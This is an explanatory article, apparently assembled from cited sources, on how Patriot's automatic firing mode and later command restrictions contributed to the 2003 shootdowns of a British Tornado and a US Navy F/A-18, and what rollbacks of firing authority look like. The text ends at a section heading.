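# Rollbacks of automatic firing authority after friendly fire and accidents

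## What does it mean to give a weapon firing authority, and to take it back?

Some air defence weapons can find an object in the sky, identify it and fire at it without a person approving the shot. Commanders formally hold engagement authority, the right to order or permit a weapon to fire. A crew in effect gives that authority to software when it switches on a setting in which the weapon fires unless somebody stops it. A rollback gives people more control over firing than they had before.

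The best documented case is Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Eighteen countries operate it, according to *Patriot*, a profile from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. A typical battery has a radar, an engagement control station, power generators and several launchers. The control station, a shelter on a truck, is the only part with people in it during a fight, according to the U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997). In Bertuccelli's *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (2004), a set of slides for a Massachusetts Institute of Technology course, a tactical control officer in the station identifies targets and decides whether to engage them, and a tactical control assistant fires the missile. Several batteries answer to a battalion, which has its own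 control van.

### One engagement, from detection to abort

The U.S. Army's field manual on air and missile defence (2020) divides every engagement into a fixed sequence of actions. For Patriot, the sequence is roughly as follows.

The radar searches a sector of sky and detects an object. The computer opens a track, a running record of the object's positions, and shows it to the crew. The computer then classifies the track by assigning it a type, such as aircraft, cruise missile or ballistic missile, and assigning the wrong type is called misclassification.

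Identification is the separate step of determining whose object is being tracked. According to the Army manual chapter *Patriot Air Defense System*, each Patriot track is labeled unknown, friendly or hostile. The main tool is identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the battery sends a coded radio question and a friendly aircraft with working equipment and the right codes sends back a coded answer. An answer is good evidence of a friend, but the lack of one could mean an enemy, a broken radio or the wrong codes. Gunners with the shoulder-fired Stinger missile hear the result as tones. Under *FM 44-46*, an Army manual, two beeps mean a positive friend, one beep a possible friend, many beeps an unknown, and silence a malfunction. There is no tone for an enemy. A Patriot crew that gets no useful reply can call up the track's flight history, Bertuccelli notes, or ask other sources such as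 a radar aircraft.

When an aircraft does not reply, someone still has to decide whether to classify it as hostile or leave it as unknown, and written criteria govern that decision. The U.S. Army allows a crew's superiors to declare an aircraft hostile if it begins an attack, appears to be in a posture to attack, or fails to give the right friendly code. Ballistic missiles have a distinctive flight path and are generally presumed hostile. This presumption makes misclassification dangerous, because once the computer has labelled an aircraft as a ballistic missile, the question of whose aircraft it is hardly comes up.

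Next the computer works out which hostile tracks threaten the places the battery defends, and in what order to engage them. Patriot's two engagement modes are the same up to this point. In semi-automatic mode, the computer shows its recommendation and waits for the operator to command the shot. In automatic mode, it carries out the engagement itself, though the operator can override it.

The operator can still intervene after the missile launches and the radar is guiding it towards the target. The console described in the U.S. Army's 1997 manual has three override commands, which differ in how late they work. "Engage hold" blocks automatic launches against one chosen track. "Cease fire" stops further shots but lets missiles already in the air continue. Only "hold fire" includes a command to destroy a missile on its way to the target.

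By Bertuccelli's rough timings for a missile attack, detection takes 20 seconds, the crew takes 10 to 60 seconds to verify and identify the track, and selecting a launcher and loading data into the interceptor takes another 20 seconds. The interceptor therefore launches after 50 to 100 seconds, depending on how long the crew takes. The Iraqi Al Samoud missile had a total flight time of three to four minutes, so in the worst case these steps take more than half of it.

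Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, sets out where a person can act in each mode. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked on and around Patriot for more than 35 years. Fitted to the steps above, the scheme looks like this:

| Step | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Radar finds the object | Same |
| Classify | Computer assigns a type; crew can check it against outside information | Same, if the crew is quick enough |
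| Identify | Crew can use IFF and other sources, and applies the rules of engagement | Same, if the crew is quick enough |
| Decide | No shot until the operator authorises it | Shot goes ahead unless the operator stops it |
| Fire | Computer launches, radar guides | Same |
| Abort | Operator can destroy the missile in flight | Same |

Only the fourth row changes outright, but that change affects how much the earlier rows matter. If the crew does nothing, the weapon fires in automatic mode but not in semi-automatic mode. A crew that wants another ten seconds to check an odd-looking track can therefore just wait in semi-automatic mode, at the risk of letting a real missile through, but in automatic mode it has to intervene first.

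Bertuccelli calls the two arrangements management by consent and management by exception. Engineers also speak of a person "in the loop", who performs or approves each action, and a person "on the loop", who watches an automated process and steps in when it goes wrong. The second job is called supervisory control, and Hawley argues that people are very bad at it. They cannot stay alert through long uneventful stretches, and when something does happen they need time to work out what is going on before they can intervene sensibly. In Hawley's view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice, even with somebody at the console. This is one insider's judgement, though it draws on much earlier research on people and automation.

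The main reason to use automatic mode is to defend against ballistic missiles, especially many at once. Hawley, who is skeptical of automatic mode, accepts that people approving each shot could not keep up with a saturation attack. Another reason is the difference in how much harm each mistake could do. Bertuccelli made the rough comparison that a missed missile might kill thousands of people, and a mistaken shot at a friendly aircraft fewer than ten. That comparison fairly reflects the pressure on a crew, although it assumes something close to the worst missile and leaves out how often each mistake happens, which matters at least as much.

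### The weapon's mode and the commander's permission

Commanders can move engagement authority to a different level of the chain of command without anyone changing the weapon's mode, which is a setting on its console.

In American practice, an area air defence commander, typically the officer who runs the joint force's air operations, controls the fires of Army batteries that belong to another command. This officer can keep the right to approve shots or delegate it to a region, a battalion, a battery or even a single team, and can choose different levels for ballistic missiles, drones and aircraft. Under what the U.S. Army calls centralised control, a battery must ask a higher headquarters before it engages a target. Under decentralised control, the headquarters watches and intervenes only when needed. In "autonomous operations", a battery has lost all contact with its headquarters and its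 commander decides alone; the term does not refer to automation. One doctrinal manual treats centralised control as the way to protect friendly aircraft, but also calls for delegating authorisation to the lowest level possible.

Firing authority also depends on the rules of engagement, the orders that state when and against what a force may fire. These include the weapons control status, which has three settings. Under "weapons hold" a unit may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under "weapons tight" it may fire at targets identified as hostile, and under "weapons free" at anything not positively identified as friendly, including unknown targets. Self-defence is normally allowed under every setting. U.S. Air Force doctrine treats it as inherent in all rules of engagement, although it may not extend to defending others. A battery can therefore normally fire even under "weapons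 hold" if its display wrongly shows a missile heading for it.

The Patriot console has separate controls for the engagement mode, the method of control, the weapons control status and the state of the launchers ("operate" or "standby"), according to the U.S. Army's 1997 manual. A crew with full authority to fire may therefore run its battery in semi-automatic mode and approve each shot, and the computer may still be in automatic mode when the crew has no authority to fire.

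Even after a crew is ordered not to fire without permission, a computer in automatic mode can still fire until somebody changes the mode, blocks the tracks one by one or puts the launchers on standby. Hawley points out that returning a launcher from standby to ready status can immediately set off an engagement if the software is still in automatic mode.

### Five kinds of rollback

The most direct way to take firing authority back is to switch the weapon from automatic to semi-automatic mode. The crew then has to approve each shot, but the weapon, its missiles and its place in the chain of command stay the same. This is about the easiest change to undo, since on Patriot the mode is set with a push button.

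A commander can instead leave the mode unchanged and add a hold, which is an extra step between the computer's decision and the launch. The hold can be physical, such as keeping launchers on standby, or procedural, such as a standing instruction to get a second opinion on every track of a certain type. Holds are quick to impose and need no new equipment, but they depend on everyone in the chain knowing that the hold is there and what lifting it will do.

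Moving engagement authority to a higher headquarters gives the decision to people who may know better where friendly aircraft are, but who are further from the radar. Requesting and receiving permission also takes time, which is scarce when a missile's whole flight lasts three or four minutes. For some targets, requiring permission will therefore amount to a ban on firing.

Redesigning the weapon is a more lasting way to take back firing authority. Engineers alter it so that it cannot fire, or cannot fire at some class of target, until a person confirms. Restoring the old behaviour then takes new software or hardware, so a tired crew or a worried commander cannot do it with a button or a radio call.

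Withdrawal removes the weapon from service, or from a particular theatre or role. This completely ends its firing authority, along with any protection it gave. If another automatic weapon takes over the job, people may have gained no control.

These measures can overlap, and a military may use several after one accident. They differ from repairs, which fix a fault without changing who or what has the authority to fire. If engineers correct software that labelled an aircraft as a missile, the weapon will probably make fewer mistakes, and that may save more lives than any change of mode. But if the weapon stays in automatic mode, it keeps its firing authority, so the correction is not a rollback. Better radio links and working IFF codes are also repairs. Training on its own moves no authority, so it is not a rollback either, but it has a large effect on whether a crew with the right to refuse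 a shot ever refuses one.

### Telling a real rollback from an apparent one

Four tests help in judging any claimed case. The first is whether there was an accident, meaning that the weapon hit something it should not have hit. Militaries can also restrict a new weapon because they are worried about it, but we can learn little from those restrictions about how militaries respond to failure, since they are evidence of caution.

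Timing alone is weak evidence that an accident caused a change, because armies also retire weapons to save money and loosen or tighten firing rules as the enemy changes. An order or inquiry that gives the accident as the reason for the change is much stronger evidence.

A formal rollback of firing authority does not necessarily increase human control. American air defence systems have long had to operate under "positive human control", but according to Hawley, nobody has clearly defined this requirement. In Hawley's experience, officials have considered it met by little more than a person at the control station. Switching to semi-automatic mode adds little human control if the crew approves whatever the computer recommends.

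Rollbacks also differ in how long they last. A hold that a commander lifts after a week and a confirmation step that stays in a weapon for decades support very different conclusions about the long-term trend in weapon autonomy.

Public information on these questions is uneven because militaries often classify the mode settings they use in the field. The U.S. Army's 1997 manual explains what the buttons do and refers readers to a secret manual for Patriot's classified capabilities and planning data. ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Air and Missile Defense* (2023), shared guidance for the American services, still has appendices on a classified network. Outsiders mostly learn about modes from inquiries or insiders, usually after something has gone wrong. A quiet return to automatic mode produces no such account, so a restriction with no recorded end may have ended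 long ago. Even for Patriot, the information came slowly. A year after the 2003 shootdowns, Bertuccelli could write only that the system was "believed to be" in automatic mode at the time.

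## How did Patriot come to shoot down a friendly aircraft in 2003?

The US Army fielded Patriot in January 1984 with an automatic mode and guidance not to use it. By March 2003, Patriot batteries in Iraq and Kuwait were operating largely automatically, and the Army was teaching crews to trust the computer. No single order accounts for the whole change, which is an example of autonomy creep, the gradual widening of what a weapon may do without human approval.

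### How automatic mode became normal

An engineer at the prime contractor once told Hawley, who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, that the logic of its automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, the first operational American anti-ballistic missile system. Safeguard was designed to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Once authorized, its computer controlled the battle. Hawley thinks that was reasonable for Safeguard, since people in a nuclear war would accept a very high risk of mistakes. Patriot works much lower, in crowded airspace where it is far easier to confuse one object with another.

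Some people in the Army nevertheless wanted automatic mode to be the normal way of using Patriot. Hawley took part in studies during its development that suggested it should not be, because the algorithms were "brittle", meaning that they handled clear cases but became unreliable in unusual or ambiguous ones. Automatic mode also gave operators few points at which they could influence the computer's logic during an engagement. The Army kept the mode because it was available and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies, but told units not to use it.

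That early objection was about aircraft, which Patriot was originally built to shoot down. From 1988 the Army gave the system a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles, and automatic mode suited those faster engagements. During the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode to fire at Iraq's crude Scud ballistic missiles. Automatic mode became normal for missiles, but the problem with aircraft remained. The mode is hard to confine to missiles in practice because the computer determines which tracks are treated as missiles.

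The Gulf War also gave Patriot a better reputation than it deserved. The Army first claimed that Patriot had intercepted 45 of 47 Scuds and later cut the number to 24, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* (2003). Joseph Cirincione, who led a congressional investigation, concluded that the best evidence supported at most four interceptions. Hawley heard anecdotes of near misses with friendly aircraft in automatic mode during that war, but they led to no action. After the war, the Army used less experienced crews and gave them less training.

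In 1992 Hawley was working on automated command and control at Fort Bliss, then the home of the Army's air defence school. Research on people and automation convinced him that the Army would run into problems if it kept using Patriot in automatic mode. He argued this with the people who developed the system and its training but, by his own account, did not persuade them. To focus the discussion, he wrote *The Human Side of Automation*, a paper that summarised the research and applied it to air defence. The project ended late that year, he moved on to other work, and the Army kept using Patriot in automatic mode.

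Twelve years later he gave the paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry into the 2003 shootdowns. A senior warrant officer on the investigating team then told him that it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". Hawley is the only source for this story, and the Army Research Laboratory did not publish a version of the paper until 2005, after the accidents, so it is a little uncertain how exact the prediction was.

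The Army had other warnings, though. CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* (2004) cited a 1996 Pentagon report of "very high" levels of fratricide (mistaken attacks on one's own side) in Patriot tests in the early 1990s. The military also confirmed cases of friendly fire by Patriots using simulated missiles in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. In one case, the battery would have shot down four F-16s flying together if its missiles had been real. Philip Coyle, who oversaw the Pentagon's operational tests from 1994 to 2001, told CBS that hitting the target had been the first priority and that preventing friendly fire got less money and attention.

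Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, traced what happened to those test results. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.) The tests showed that Patriot misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully fix the fault in later software, and training and operating procedures did not cover it. People assumed that operators would catch the computer's mistakes, but nobody tested this. Meanwhile, the crew's job changed "by degrees" from operating the weapon to supervising it, but the Army did not change how it chose and trained crews to match.

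Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, puts most of the blame on how the military buys software. Contractors worked from requirements fixed years in advance, and operators first tried the product when it was nearly finished, too late for a redesign. On this view, better drills for the 2003 crews could only partly have solved the problem.

### The loss of Tornado ZG710

A Patriot missile hit the Royal Air Force Tornado ZG710 over Kuwait at 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003. It was still 22 March in Britain, so some accounts give that date. The fullest public official account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a six-page summary of an RAF board of inquiry's findings.

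The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base. Its navigator had checked that the IFF switches were set correctly. The pilot had just begun to descend, and the aircraft was at 17,938 feet.

A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. FlightGlobal (2004), an aviation news service, reported that the crew had up to 50 tracks to monitor and that the battery had engaged an Iraqi missile the day before. As the Tornado descended, its flight path came to match the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The screen showed such a missile coming straight at the battery. The battery sent an IFF query and got no answer. The crew fired in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed, at a range of about 25 km. The two men aboard the Tornado, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams,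 died instantly.

The board named eight contributory factors:

- The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad. They covered types from all over the world, and the board thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.
- The rules of engagement for anti-radiation missiles were too weak to stop a crew from shooting a misclassified friendly aircraft in self-defence.
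- Firing doctrine and training taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Training had focused on generic threats and had neglected both Iraq's actual weapons and false alarms.
- The battery was operating "autonomously", with no direct link to its battalion. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace.
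- The battery could send encrypted IFF queries, known as Mode 4, but did not have the codes for Mode 1, the simpler unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used. Its poor communications may have made the codes harder to get.
- The Tornado's own IFF had a fault. The board found no firm evidence that it had answered a single query during the whole mission. The likeliest cause was a power failure of a kind that the cockpit might not display.
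- The planners of the return route had not taken account of where the Patriot batteries were and where their missiles could reach. The Tornado followed the published speeds and heights correctly.
- The instructions to aircrew on flying without IFF were misleading.

In the fourth item, "autonomous" again means cut off from headquarters. The board attributed the misclassification to the criteria in the computer, although FlightGlobal attributed it to operating in "autonomous mode". Isolation left the crew with little to check the computer against. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, the other Tornado in the pair had a working IFF. A crew with the full air picture might have noticed that its "missile" was flying with a friendly aircraft.

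The summary does not rank the eight factors. McCarthy (2013), in the MIT thesis *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, singles out the wrong label and the failure to identify the aircraft as friendly. The battery had no Mode 1 codes and no data link, so it depended on Mode 4 alone, which failed.

One undetected fault in the aircraft weakened all three safeguards against shooting it down: the computer's classification, IFF and the person at the console. Patriot treated the lack of an IFF reply as one of the signs of a hostile missile, and the British board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the classification. The crew then had only that classification and the same missing IFF reply to go on. The British findings therefore do not really support *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, which describes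 the accident as the failure of three independent safeguards. The accident also looks less like a freak coincidence, since any friendly aircraft with a dead transponder and a similar descent towards a similarly isolated battery would have been in danger.

US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. It found no negligence and disciplined nobody, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The head of RAF Strike Command recommended a live IFF check with every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure, neither of which reduced Patriot's authority to fire automatically.

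### How long did the crew have, and who fired?

Published figures for the decision time range from less than 10 seconds to about one minute. The Ministry of Defence gives "about one minute to decide whether to engage", FlightGlobal gives less than a minute, and Hawley's 2007 report gives less than 10 seconds. The Cove repeats the figure of about one minute and gives three minutes for the time from the aircraft's classification to its destruction.

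The figures differ partly because they time different things. The three minutes include the missile's flight. That still seems long, because an interceptor averaging a kilometre per second would cover 25 km in under half a minute, and the Tornado had only just begun the descent that set off the misclassification. The Cove cites no source for the three minutes. Hawley had access to the classified inquiry reports, so his 10 seconds may well refer to something real, such as the last step before launch. But he mentions it in passing, in a sentence about ballistic missiles, and the computer had not labelled the Tornado as one.

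The British board was closest to the event. It had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses, and it shared information with the parallel US Army investigation. About one minute is the best available figure while the American files are not public. In that time a crew could doubt a track, but perhaps not resolve the doubt over a relayed radio link. The board also thought the aircraft would probably have survived if the crew had waited, because the computer would have reclassified the track as its flight path changed.

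Sources disagree more seriously about how automatic the shot was. CNAS reports that the battery was in semi-automatic mode, which it calls semi-autonomous, and that the operator approved the engagement, but it gives no source for the mode. Bertuccelli's slides say only that the shootdowns are "believed" to have happened in automatic mode. CBS called Patriot "almost completely automatic". The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, described the wartime operating protocol as "largely automatic" but didn't specify this battery's mode. Hawley's account of the following days also implies that batteries had been in automatic mode all along.

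The Ministry of Defence does not name the mode either, but it states that the crew "launched the missile" and had to decide whether to engage. That wording fits authorising a shot better than failing to stop one. The accounts may also be compatible. Hawley refers to batteries in "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode", which suggests that a crew could let the computer fire at ballistic missiles and still approve shots at other targets. Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, so the crew could have had to approve that shot. This is an inference from one phrase, and no public document settles the question.

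Most likely, then, a person fired at the Tornado because they trusted the computer. The Army had trained the crew into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. If this reading is right, switching from automatic to semi-automatic mode would not have saved the Tornado, because the battery already needed the crew's approval to fire, and the crew gave it.

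### The F-16 that fired back

A day or two later, a US Air Force F-16 pilot near Najaf in Iraq received a warning that a radar was targeting the aircraft. The pilot thought the radar belonged to an enemy missile site and fired a radar-seeking missile at it. The radar was part of a Patriot battery, and the missile knocked it out but injured nobody. The Los Angeles Times dates this to 24 March, while CBS and FlightGlobal date it to 25 March.

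Robert Riggs, a television reporter who was with the battery, told CBS that its screens had shown nonexistent ballistic missiles and labelled friendly aircraft as missiles. Once, a technician from the manufacturer, Raytheon, ran into a command post shouting at the crew not to shoot. Pilots were nervous too. Trench Art's article about the clash between the F-16 and the battery quotes the historian Benjamin Lambeth as saying that some had released decoys and manoeuvred hard to escape a Patriot's radar lock while asking radar aircraft crews to get the battery to break it off.

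Central Command insisted at the time that the Tornado and F-16 incidents were "separate and distinct", though it was considering changes in procedure, according to FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet*. The immediate causes were different, but both incidents began when a Patriot battery treated a friendly aircraft as a possible target.

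### Two errors in 41,000 flights

Patriot shot down a second friendly aircraft, a US Navy F/A-18, on 2 April. These two losses can make Patriot look safe or dangerous, depending on the total they are compared with.

The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the 30 days of the war. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is one in 20,500, or about 0.005%. About 60 Patriot batteries were in the region, which gives nearly 2.5 million possible pairings of a battery with a friendly flight (60 × 41,000). That is an upper limit on encounters, because most flights never came near most batteries, but even a much smaller number would give a very low error rate per encounter.

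However, American batteries carried out only 11 engagements. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two (18%) were against friendly aircraft. Ding and CBS get 25% by counting the F-16 incident as a third error among 12 engagements. But the battery did not launch at the F-16, so 18% is the right figure for shots fired.

Both rates describe the same two accidents. Write F for the number of friendly flights, e for the chance that Patriot shoots down a friend on any one flight, and M for the number of real missiles it engages. The share of engagements that hit friends is then:

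(F × e) ÷ (F × e + M) = (41,000 × 1/20,500) ÷ (41,000 × 1/20,500 + 9) = 2 ÷ 11

The error rate e is tiny, but it applies to a very large number of flights, while Patriot had only nine missiles to engage correctly. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles at defended areas and Patriot had engaged them all, with the same two mistakes, the friendly share of its engagements would have been 0.2%. If Iraq had fired none, the share would have been 100%, with the same software and crews. To get the share down to 1% in the actual war, Patriot would have needed an error rate of about one in 450,000 flights, about 1/22 of its actual rate.

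The 18% figure is imprecise because it is based on only two accidents. The usual 95% confidence interval for their share of engagements runs from about 2% to 52%. Whatever the exact share, when nearly everything in the sky is friendly, a noticeable share of even a very accurate classifier's "hostile" labels will be wrong.

The one in 20,500 rate is useful to a pilot planning a flight, but a crew looking at a hostile symbol needs to know how often such symbols are wrong. The 18% rate is closer to that, though probably too low because it leaves out the false tracks that crews saw and did not shoot at. Nothing in the crews' training prepared them for how often the symbols were wrong. Coyle told the Los Angeles Times that no Iraqi aircraft were flying, so almost by definition any aircraft in the air was American or British.

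The figures are worse for anti-radiation missiles. All nine real targets were ballistic missiles, so the only "anti-radiation missile" that an American Patriot battery engaged in the war was the Tornado. The British board's complaint about the broad criteria therefore seems the most important on its list. The software was written to detect every such missile in the world, although Iraq, as far as the published record shows, never fired one at a Patriot battery.

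Readiness to fire is easier to justify when the threat is a ballistic missile aimed at troops or cities than when it is an anti-radiation missile. By Bertuccelli's rough figures, a ballistic missile that gets through could kill thousands and a mistaken shot fewer than ten, so firing makes sense even if the chance that the track is real is only about 1%. The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, since none of the nine missiles caused any damage or deaths. An anti-radiation missile, however, targets the radar, which has no one in it. The F-16 fired a missile of this kind, and the Army lost a radar but no lives. Losing a radar does leave the troops behind it exposed for a while, but a crew that weighed that risk against the lives of two airmen would have had good reason to wait.

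## What did commanders change during the 2003 war?

Commanders restricted Patriot twice during the roughly three weeks American forces took to reach Baghdad. After the Tornado loss on 23 March, batteries began keeping their launchers on standby so that the computer could not fire at once. A battery working this way shot down a US Navy F/A-18 about ten days later. The Air Force then withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence.

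Neither order is public. Most of what outsiders know comes from Hawley, whom the Army asked in 2004 to assess what had gone wrong, and from journalists with sources in the units.

### Launchers on standby

According to Hawley, after the Tornado loss commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode. The computer still detected tracks, classified them and picked targets, but it could not launch a missile until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley infers the motive, writing that commanders "apparently" wanted a second look before the system engaged.

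The standby arrangement may have been one of the "procedural changes" that FlightGlobal reported Central Command was considering. No public source shows who ordered it, on what day, or whether every battery followed it.

The arrangement did not change the batteries' permission to fire. In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004) reports that he noticed no change in the rules of engagement while embedded with a Patriot battalion, and a battalion could still launch without approval from higher command.

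Crews had a second reason to distrust the computer. Their screens showed missiles that did not exist, and these outnumbered the aircraft shown as missiles. Riggs saw an officer write daily reports on the problem for higher command. The battalion commander demanded an explanation from Raytheon's representative, and the company's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks for crews to practise on. A battery in Jordan had similar trouble before the invasion, but the U.S. Army's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an internal information paper, records that Patriot sites in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan did not share information about such anomalies. A hold was a sensible precaution because nobody could explain the fault.

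After the second loss, some critics said the Army should have gone much further. Cirincione told the Los Angeles Times that it should have stood Patriot down until it knew why the system was shooting at planes. Coyle said that if crews could not tell a missile from an aircraft, they needed much more restrictive rules of engagement. But standing Patriot down in March would have left troops less protected from Iraqi missiles. On 20 March, a battery shot one down over Kuwait and, according to Army commanders, protected 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters.

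### The loss of the F/A-18

Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk after a bombing raid near Karbala, about 50 miles from Baghdad. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident McDonnell Douglas F/A-18C Hornet 164974*, a record that users can edit, puts the loss of his jet at 00:45 local time on 3 April. Most accounts use 2 April, which was still the date in Washington.

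The Patriot batteries below were protecting the Army's 3rd Infantry Division. Intelligence officers had told Riggs's battalion to expect heavy attacks around Karbala with chemical warheads, so the crews were on high alert. Central Command's summary of its inquiry, Riggs's Army sources and Hawley together give this sequence:

1. A battery detected what it took for an Iraqi ballistic missile and told the battalion's command centre, where the staff also designated the track as a missile.
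2. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, detected a missile too. Its display put the predicted impact point on the battery's own position. Riggs identifies this unit as Echo Battery.
3. The tactical director, the officer running the air battle at the command centre, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready."
4. Echo's software was in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. Once the launchers were ready, it fired two interceptors.
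5. The crew could have called up a page of data showing whether the track was moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. The interceptors left before anyone could check it.
6. White saw two flashes through his night-vision equipment, reported them by radio and tried to evade. The interceptors destroyed his aircraft less than ten seconds later. Echo's screens showed a destroyed missile, and the crew was euphoric.

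Press reports of the summary differ over the third step. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the summary: the centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status", and two interceptors were launched. The quoted wording matches both Hawley and Riggs, so the Post's paraphrase probably combined the order and the launch.

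Central Command also found that soldiers had violated procedures for obtaining launch status, but it did not explain how in its summary. Perhaps somebody was required to confirm the track before readying a launcher and did not. This would be hard to establish now because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's electronic data recorders were working.

### A missile that was not there

Central Command concluded that the crews had mistaken the F/A-18 for a missile but did not explain how. Hawley says the missile track was false and attributes it to electromagnetic interference between radars. The Army command in charge of Patriot during the war wrote only that interfering signals could have contributed, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*.

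Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a long-standing critic of Patriot, worked out how interference could turn an aircraft into a missile. A radar measures distance by timing the gap between sending a pulse and receiving its echo. If two similar radars are watching the same aircraft, one may pick up the echo of the other's pulse and time it from the wrong starting point. Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, sets out the geometry, which gives a distance error of:

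(c × Δt + ΔR) ÷ 2

Here c is the speed of light, Δt is the difference between the times when the two radars sent their pulses, and ΔR is the difference between their distances from the aircraft. A Δt of 100 microseconds moves the ghost 15 km from the real aircraft. If Δt also drifted by about seven microseconds every second, the ghost would seem to approach or recede at roughly three times the speed of sound, the top speed Riggs gives for the Iraqi missiles.

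Postol's mechanism, which he calls an informed guess, would reconcile the official finding with Hawley's, because a real F/A-18 would have produced a track for a missile that did not exist.

Interference between the radars would also explain why a second battery's report made matters worse. In the summary's words, the crews and the command centre became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". Agreement between two radars is good evidence if their mistakes are independent. If each radar showed a false missile one time in 100, two independent radars would both do so only one time in 10,000. But if the radars interfere with each other, one cause can produce both errors, and the chance of a shared mistake may be close to one in 100.

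A false track alone should have wasted two interceptors and harmed nobody. But these were PAC-3s, a new type that switches on its own radar seeker as it nears its target and destroys the target by colliding with it. Hawley says the seeker had no missile to detect and locked on to the nearby F/A-18 instead. He thinks White was in the wrong place at the wrong time, while Postol thinks the interceptor's design was at fault. In MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), Postol said that an interceptor should search only a limited area, and that those fired at the friendly aircraft had made large course corrections to reach them. If he is right, engineers could have made false tracks much less deadly without changing the automatic mode.

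### Why the second look never happened

The tactical director, in Hawley's account, wanted to get the launchers ready and had not decided to fire. He either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. What his order did depended on that setting:

| Software mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch possible | Launch only if the operator approves |
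| Automatic | No launch possible | Launch at any track that meets the criteria, unless the operator stops it |

In semi-automatic mode, readying the launchers only prepares them to fire, and firing takes a separate decision. In automatic mode, if a qualifying track is already on the screen, the system fires once the launchers are ready. Riggs's sources described the order to ready the launchers as having "cocked the gun", but it also caused the system to fire.

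The standby arrangement therefore let people veto automatic fire only until they prepared to respond to a track, which was when they most needed to check the track. The person giving the order was also in a different vehicle from the console where the mode was set.

Commanders could have kept the two decisions separate by putting the software in semi-automatic mode and leaving the launchers ready. They may have avoided this because automatic mode was the standard way to fight ballistic missiles, though no public source gives their reasoning. Semi-automatic mode might not have saved White, because Echo's crew could well have approved the shot. They had a convincing missile symbol, a second battery's report and a predicted impact on their own position within seconds.

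Other crews did use extra time well that night and the next day. About 100 miles to the south, Alpha Battery's screen reclassified the other F/A-18 from an unknown track to an enemy missile. Alpha received orders to launch, according to Riggs. But it was further from the supposed missile and had longer to decide, and its officers held fire to examine the flight data. The next day, Echo's radar showed 15 ballistic missiles at once while the battery was out of contact with its command centre. Echo had authority to fire in that situation, but its officers held fire because they no longer trusted the system. Riggs's sources believed that the 15 tracks were friendly aircraft.

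Computers in automatic mode with ready launchers would probably have fired in both cases, so these batteries probably had some hold in place, either standby launchers or semi-automatic mode. This is some evidence for holds in general, but both cases come from unnamed sources in a single news report, and Echo held its fire only after it had killed a pilot.

### Blame

An Army board of inquiry recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director for not terminating the engagement after the launch, when, in the board's view, there was enough evidence to do so.

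Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and the board's reasoning was an obvious case of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as predictable once it is known. The crews had done what the Army trained them to do, their commanders had encouraged it, and people generally believed the system was reliable. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew they had hit an F/A-18.

The timing supports Hawley, because White had less than ten seconds between seeing the flashes and being hit. In that time the director would have had to realise that his order had fired the missiles, recognise that the track was false and get an abort command to the battery. It would have been more reasonable to criticise the director for the order itself, particularly if he had skipped a required check. Even then, the Army would have borne some of the responsibility, because it had set up a system in which a routine-sounding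 instruction could fire a missile.

The reprimand may never have been issued. When Central Command released its summary in December 2004, a spokeswoman told The Washington Post that "no disciplinary action was warranted", although the Army does not always count a reprimand as disciplinary action. Central Command had held the findings for review, and took more than 20 months to publish them. White's father, who had flown for the Air Force in Vietnam, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

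### The Air Force withdraws permission

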